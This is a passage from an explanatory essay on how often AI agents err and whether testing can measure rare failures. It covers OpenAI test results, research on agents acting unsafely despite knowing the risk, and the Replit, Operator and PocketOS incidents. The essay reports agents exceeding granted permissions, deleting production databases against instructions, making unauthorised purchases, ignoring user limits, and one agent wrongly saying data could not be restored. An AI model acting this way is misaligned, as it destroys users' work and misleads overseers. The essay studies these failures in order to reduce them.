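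Some error rates hardly changed. OpenAI also tests whether models ask the user for confirmation when its rules require it. On the general version of this test, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.94, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.93. For financial transactions, the scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00. That leaves little room for improvement on the test, but an agent that fails once in 300 times and one that fails once in a million would both score 1.00 after rounding.

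The largest reported fall came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the developer site Tenten, GPT-5.6 Sol showed unintended behaviour 22.0% of the time in OpenAI's internal test of agents operating computers, compared with 2.4% for Astra. An automatic review of the agents' actions lowered those rates to 4.3% and 1.8%, removing about 80% of Sol's errors but only 25% of Astra's. Perhaps the mistakes Astra still made resembled reasonable actions, which made them harder for the review to detect.

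In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. This overstepping may be closer to misconduct than to accident, but OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic workplace settings. A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, data and training at once, so these results show how fast error rates can fall but not which change was responsible.

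### Guessing at facts

Developers' choices in training are easier to see in how often models guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures this on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates on what share of them the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know:

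$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{abstentions}}$$

In October and November 2026 the firm reported hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this rate is the share to which it gives a false answer rather than declining, so it does not measure how often the model is wrong overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest makes about 6 errors, while one that answers 40 correctly and gives false answers to only 11% of the rest makes about 7.

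All four are leading models trained on enormous amounts of text, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost 15. The quantity of data seems unlikely to explain this. A more plausible cause is that the models were rewarded differently for answering and abstaining, although they also ran with different amounts of reasoning, which could also affect how often they guess.

Two of OpenAI's older models are easier to compare because they knew about equally many answers on the SimpleQA test. The same formula gives guessing rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the newer model's advantage came from abstaining more often rather than from knowing more.

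A support agent with a high guessing rate might refund one of two orders without asking which the customer meant. However, a quiz about facts is only indirect evidence of how an agent will act. A low rate can also mean that the model answers too few questions, since a model that abstained on every question would have a guessing rate of zero.

A lower error rate per claim may also barely reduce the share of replies that contain an error. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but the share of replies with at least one error fell by only 3%, because GPT-5.5 made more claims per reply. If the chance that a claim is wrong falls from 2% to 1.5% while replies grow from 10 claims to 13, the share of replies with an error falls only from 18.3% to 17.8%. Giving an agent longer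 tasks can cancel the benefit of a lower per-step error rate in the same way.

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported errors by older models. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors overall and repeated the reported errors significantly less often. The larger drop in reported errors is only weak evidence that models learn to avoid known mistakes first, because even a new model that was no more accurate would probably make many of its mistakes in other places.

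### Knowing a risk without acting on it

A model can also have the knowledge it needs and still act wrongly. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 328 cases from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In each, an agent had done something risky. For example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

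The researchers turned each case into three tests. They first described the situation in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. Next they showed it the full record of the agent's actions and asked the same question. Finally, they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky action and let it choose what to do. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time from the general description and 78% of the time, on average, from the full record. When they had to act, they behaved completely safely in only 13% of cases.

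That last figure overstates how often agents do harm, because the researchers selected situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and because anything short of a perfect safety score counts as a failure. The gap between knowing and acting is still striking, though simple measures closed much of it. The table shows how often four of the models acted safely.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Added safety instructions | Second copy of the model checks each action |
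|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |

If a reminder to be careful can triple a model's success rate, its main problem was not a lack of information about risks, so more training text about the dangers of deleting files would probably have helped little. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers had done most of their safety training on conversations, where a model only has to produce the right text.

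They also found that the gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models, and concluded that scaling alone may not solve the problem. However, their models date from 2023 to early 2025, and some later models do much better on the same set of tasks. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, had two models score agents for safety and helpfulness, each on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores below come from one of these scoring models, Qwen 3 32B.

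| Agent | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.39 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.53 | 2.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.54 | 2.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.77 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.44 | 2.52 |
| GPT-5 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 2.49 |

The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but is only slightly safer. GPT-5 mini, a small version of GPT-5, is much safer than GPT-4.1 and about as helpful. This suggests that how OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models mattered more than size, though the company has not published enough detail to confirm it. Newer models are not always safer, as the slightly lower score for GPT-5.2 shows.

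### Whether caution survives later training

Developers train models in stages, and a later stage can undo what a model learned in an earlier one. Plaut reviews previous experiments on chat models, which found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Plaut asks whether such fine-tuning would also make an agent less cautious when carrying out legitimate requests.

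He used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All four tended to act at the first opportunity. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B found a record of 1,000 mg twice a day and raised the dose to 1,500 mg without asking anyone.

Plaut first trained the models to be safer, using direct preference optimization. Each training example paired two runs on the same task, and training made the model more likely to produce runs like the one that had scored higher for safety and less likely to produce runs like the other. The pairs came from half of ToolEmu's 144 tasks, and safety rose sharply on the other half, which he had held out for testing. After this training, Qwen responded to the metformin request by asking the user to confirm the new dose.

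He then trained the safer models again, this time on pairs chosen for helpfulness, and measured how much of the improvement remained:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safe, then helpful}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{helpful}}}$$

Each $S$ is the safety score after the training named below it. For example, if safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model that scored 2.34 after both would have a persistence of 84%. The actual average was also 84%. Individual models ranged from 64% to slightly above 100%, which could be due to chance.

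The order of training mattered greatly. When models were trained for helpfulness first and safety second, they lost almost all of their gain in helpfulness. Across all the combinations Plaut tried, models that became safer generally became less helpful, and training on both goals together only produced another compromise. This trade-off is not inevitable, because the training data contained runs that scored highly on both. An agent could achieve this by looking up missing information before acting, or by offering the user a clear choice. The small models did not learn to do this consistently, perhaps because there were fewer suitable pairs for the combined goal.

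Plaut points out that he tested only one training method and one set of tasks, and that none of the models was close to the best available. He also could not rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to have much effect on the models' caution. The experiment shows that later training need not erase an agent's caution, but not that caution would survive the far longer training that leading models receive.

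### Training that teaches the wrong lesson

Even correct examples can encourage an agent to guess. Suppose a company fine-tunes its support agent on thousands of correct answers about warranties, many of which were absent from the model's pretraining data. The model can fit those examples by memorising each one. It can also pick up a general habit of stating a plausible warranty period whether or not it has learned the real one, which would produce false answers about products missing from the examples. A developer can reduce this danger by testing beforehand which facts the model already gives correctly, and by using examples in which the agent looks up the rest or replies that it doesn't know.

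Incorrect examples raise error rates more directly. Suppose an agent working from the written policy skips the required check on 0.2% of refunds. If its developer fine-tunes it on the records in which clerks skipped the check 1% of the time, it will skip the check more often, and more records from the same clerks will bring its rate closer to 1%.

Reinforcement learning can have side effects too, because rewarding a model for finishing tasks may also reward haste. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut off records of its own coding sessions partway through and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking each continue them with simulated tools. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore the user's limits on code changes, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. Almost all of these cases were minor, and OpenAI rated 0.01% of each model's continuations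 as serious. OpenAI did not trace the change to a particular kind of training, so haste is only a possible explanation. GPT-5.5 also had the best score in its system card for avoiding destructive actions, so one kind of wrong action had become rarer while others became more common.

### The price of the next tenfold cut

If error rates fell like the data term in the original Chinchilla formula, each tenfold cut would require 3,700 times as much data. Errors can fall faster when one rule applies throughout a task and the examples show it clearly. Ten times as many examples may then cut the error rate to about a tenth. The table compares the two cases for an imaginary agent that errs 10% of the time after 1,000 examples.

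| Target error rate | Examples needed if errors fall like the data term | Examples needed if errors fall in proportion to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 14 billion | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 52 trillion | 1 million |

The middle column is only an illustration, because Chinchilla's exponent describes loss and nobody has shown that the rate of wrong actions follows it. More text may reduce factual errors even less than that column implies, because a larger collection also contains more facts that appear only once. In the right-hand column, each cut still takes ten times the resources of the last, although the total remains feasible for much longer.

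Developers need less training data if they create the situations in which an agent fails. If users make conflicting edits in one coding session out of 1,000, and the agent destroys their work in 34% of those sessions, a developer would need about 294,000 ordinary sessions to see 100 such failures. If a simulated user makes a conflicting edit every time, about 294 sessions are enough. Targeted training probably works better than more data of the same kind largely because nearly all of it covers cases that the agent has not mastered.

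The advantage shrinks as the agent improves. When the agent fails in 1% of the staged sessions, the developer needs 10,000 sessions to see 100 failures, and at 0.1% the developer needs 100,000. Harder staged conflicts can raise the failure rate again, as long as they still resemble what users do. OpenAI's published results do not show how the amount of training needed for each tenfold cut in failures changes in practice. The fall from 22.0% to 2.4% between Sol and Astra is slightly less than one tenfold cut, and an estimate would need at least two, along with the amount of training behind each.

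Developers can only stage a failure they know about. OpenAI introduced simulated users after noticing that its coding agents destroyed people's edits, which happened often enough at the time to be easy to spot. If an agent makes another mistake once in a million sessions, its developer would have to examine about 100 million ordinary sessions to collect 100 examples, and recognise the mistake each time.

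## What risk remains and whether testing can measure it

An error rate of one in a million can be excellent or unacceptable, depending on how many actions an agent takes and how much harm each mistake causes.

### From error rates to expected harm

If an agent takes $N$ actions and errs on a share $p$ of them, and an error costs $s$ on average, the expected harm is

$$H = p\,N\,s$$

If a provider's agents take ten million actions a day and make one serious error per million, they make ten serious errors a day, or about 3,650 a year. The table applies the same rate to three kinds of work, with an assumed cost for each error.

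| Work | Cost of one error | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails that staff check before sending | $1 | $10 |
| Refunding customers | $80 | $800 |
| Paying suppliers | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Errors in drafts do little harm mainly because someone reads the draft before it has any effect. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) suggests a success rate between 99.9% and 99.999% for agents that work alone in critical infrastructure. No agent came close to that range in March 2026. Even at 99.999%, ten million actions a day would result in 100 errors a day.

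An average cost per error can hide which errors cause most of the harm. If 99 of every 100 errors cost $10 each and the other costs $100,000, that one error accounts for about 99% of the harm. A developer who used training to eliminate all the $10 errors would reduce the number of errors by 99% but the harm by only about 1%. Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety engineers therefore assess how often a part fails separately from how bad the failure is.

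Random errors would occur about ten times a day throughout the year, but a systematic error could occur all 3,650 times on the day a refund rule changes, before anyone notices the first.

### How much a clean test shows

The calculation needs a value for $p$, and rare errors are hard to measure. Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent test runs without a mistake. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives a clean test a 5% chance satisfies

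$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. A thousand clean runs therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. A single error during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million runs. For a support desk with 10,000 requests a year, three million runs amount to 300 years of work.

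To be likely to pass a test of three million actions without a mistake, an agent has to be much better than the target of one error in a million. An agent with exactly the target error rate has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 58 million.

The rule also holds only if the examiner notices every error. If the examiner misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The runs must also be independent draws from the requests that the agent will meet in use. If a developer runs ten requests 100 times each and the agent's errors are systematic, the 1,000 runs count as only ten. Finding no errors then shows only that the agent fails on fewer than about 26% of requests.

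Engineers had this problem long before language models. Normal testing can't come close to confirming aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this target is less extreme than it sounds, because it still gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the target excludes software faults, which they consider unreasonable.

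In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

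Agents are easier to copy than flight computers. A million copies running day and night would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. A system that gets one input a day, but can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. But they warn that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. At $2 a check, checking three million refunds would cost $6 million.

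Littlewood and Strigini put the limit another way. If software has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability is one half, so an agent that has worked for a month without a serious error has an even chance of working another month without one.

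Other evidence, such as the developer's record, can help. If a training method has met its target on all of $n$ earlier models, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that the next will meet it too. After eight successes that chance is 90%, assuming the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures improves confidence only modestly.

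Finding and fixing errors during the test doesn't help much either. In one command-and-control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, as can retraining a model, so strictly the failure-free test run has to start again after each change.

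According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate the reliability this software needs.

### Forecasting errors too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test does not show how likely the agent was to fail. An agent may answer two messages correctly when its chance of error was one in a million on the first and one in a hundred on the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict failures that do not appear in a small test.

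They first estimate, for each query in the sample, the probability that the model responds in the unwanted way, either by running the query many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. Then they look only at the ten riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that the riskiest one in $n$ queries reaches. In their data it roughly followed

$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

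where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to those ten queries. The formula can then be extended to much larger values of $n$.

Suppose a refund desk tests its agent on 1,000 messages. The riskiest 10 (one in 100) each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a wrong refund, and the riskiest single message (one in 1,000) has a one-in-10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance goes from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third for a tenfold increase in messages. The formula assumes that every further tenfold increase will shrink it by another third.

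| Riskiest message in | Chance of a wrong refund | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The desk would probably see no wrong refunds in its test, but it would learn that a few of its next 100,000 messages may be quite dangerous.

The researchers tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample underestimated it 72% of the time.

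Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models with different instructions would answer multiple-choice questions by picking options such as seeking power. Neither experiment involved accidental errors by agents at work, and the queries were synthetic. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample, while a large provider might need forecasts for a million times as many. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

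More basically, the method works only if the riskiest queries in the sample resemble the riskiest ones in use. If one message in 100,000 contains an old discount code that the agent always misreads, a sample of 1,000 messages has only a 1% chance of including one with the code. The other messages may show no sign of the problem. The method is therefore better suited to risks that rise gradually from one query to the next than to isolated systematic faults.

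Rare errors can also be estimated by sampling from a model that makes them often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws outputs from an unsafe version of a model and weights each one by the real model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the real model makes a wrong refund once in 10,000 runs and the unsafe version does so in half its runs. In 500 runs of the unsafe version, about 250 will produce wrong refunds, each with a weight of 0.0002. Adding these weights and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, the real model's error rate. In 500 runs of the real model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no wrong refunds.

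Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate how often harmful outputs occur at about this rate. But their estimate is for one input at a time, so someone still has to choose the inputs. And an unsafe version of the model that never makes a particular mistake cannot be used to estimate how often the real model makes it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even rarer outputs, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, for which ordinary sampling is impractical. OpenAI simulates real use to estimate how often its models misbehave, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this method also becomes less precise as the behaviour gets rarer.

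### What caused three recent accidents

Accidents in real use show which errors testing missed, but seldom why they happened. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, who had told it to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then said a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it anyway.

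The mistake did damage because the agent had excessive permissions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach production data. Missing information is a poor explanation for the mistake, since Lemkin had given the agent the instruction. It is harder to say whether the agent would usually have ignored it. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model composes such an explanation afterwards, like any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", according to NDTV. The most direct way to separate chance from systematic error would be to restore the conversation and a copy of the database, then run the agent from that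 point many times.

OpenAI's Operator caused a smaller accident earlier in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a delivery without asking him. OpenAI's rules required the user's confirmation, so the agent again had the relevant instruction. In tests, OpenAI's later models nearly always ask before financial transactions. If Operator was at all similar, the purchase was unusual for it, but one purchase can't show whether the error was a rare chance event or a fault that recurred on every order of that kind. A payment step that only the user could complete would have prevented the purchase in either case.

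The third case is better documented. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the database in nine seconds with a single command to the cloud provider Railway. Rental firms lost bookings, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car.

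Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how several weaknesses combined when an AI agent deleted a production environment. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key that was meant for a limited purpose but gave broad powers. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, and the newest separate backup was months old.

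The agent also lacked information that, unlike a customer's unspoken wish, it could have looked up. In the explanation quoted by Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Accounts of its instructions conflict. Business Today says the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", but the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. If there was such a command, its ambiguity was partly at fault. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who had customers to answer to and may have recognized the other companies' responsibility more readily than his own.

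Permissions are the best-supported explanation for the size of the loss in the two database cases, and the one that engineers can check without rerunning anything. The cause of the wrong choice remains uncertain in all three cases. Repeating a question can help reveal a systematic failure even when the wording of the answers varies by chance. Rabanser and colleagues report that ten journalists asked New York City's chatbot for businesses the same question and got different answers, all of them wrong.

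News reports also cannot supply an error rate. They count the deleted databases but not the sessions in which agents left databases alone.

### Self-driving cars and their accident rate

Operators of self-driving cars record every mile their cars drive. The software that drives these cars relies heavily on models trained on data, and people do the same job, so their crash rates can be compared. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

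| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row amounts to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small enough number that it could be low by chance. Waymo's true rate might correspond to as many as nine crashes over that distance, which would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers.

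Waymo made the comparison itself, although it uses crash reports that the government requires and publishes the list so that others can check it. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear about some human crashes, and Waymo corrects for this only in the middle row, so the top row may understate its advantage. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand and that catastrophic crashes are rare (Quartz, 2026). If human drivers had a certain kind of disaster once per 100 million miles, they would have fewer than three in the distance Waymo has covered, so even if Waymo had none, that would not quite show with 95% confidence that its cars were better at avoiding them.

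A model can perform well on average and still repeat the same error. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software fix that it said it had finished installing in November.

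In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix had worked in 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

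Closed roads caused similar trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that earlier in 2026, cars had driven past signs closing a ramp. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then issued another recall for closed lanes while still working on the remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. They would hardly have shown up in its accident statistics anyway, because the human figures in the comparison leave out freeways.

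If driving software ignores school buses, every car in the fleet has the same fault, whereas a person who ignores them is only one bad driver. The shared fault is also easier to find and, if the remedy works, can be removed from every car at once.

### Better than people or below a fixed limit

Waymo defends its cars by pointing out that they cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. By this standard, society should accept a system once it does less harm than what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point about surgery, where surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. A very low fixed limit on failures can therefore lead to more deaths. If regulators had allowed driverless cars only one serious crash per billion miles, Waymo's cars would have missed that limit, and human drivers covering the same 271 million miles would probably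 have had 58 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's three.

A human standard is also much easier to test. By the 3/n rule, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would show that a car has a lower rate than the human 0.21 per million miles. Showing a rate below one per billion miles would take three billion miles, eleven times as far as Waymo has driven. If clerks at a support desk get 1% of refunds wrong, 300 test requests without an error would show that an agent does better.

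An agent that errs less often than a person can still do more harm, because it is cheap enough to use on far more requests. Clerks who get 1% of 10,000 requests wrong make 100 mistakes, while an agent that gets 0.5% of a million requests wrong makes 5,000. The comparison also needs a human error rate, which few offices measure and which depends on the people included. The average for drivers includes drunk ones, so a careful driver may reasonably want a self-driving car that drives better than a careful person, not just better than average.

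Some kinds of failure have no good human equivalent. A clerk who misunderstood a storage system could also delete a company's data, but would probably take longer than the agent's nine seconds and might hesitate at the last step. Supporters of a fixed limit can argue that a company should not have to accept a small chance of ruin just because its agent handles everyday refunds better than a clerk. Aviation sets a limit like this on catastrophic failures, and it applies regardless of how the average flight goes.

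American regulators have used a mix of both approaches. They let Waymo carry passengers on city streets, where its record is better than that of human drivers, but they demand repairs for particular faults, and California closed its freeways to the cars although nobody had been hurt there. A company could treat its agents the same way. A few hundred or a few thousand tests would be enough to compare how the agents and its clerks handle ordinary refunds. The company could deny the agents permission to delete the customer database, because no practical number of tests could establish a low enough error rate.
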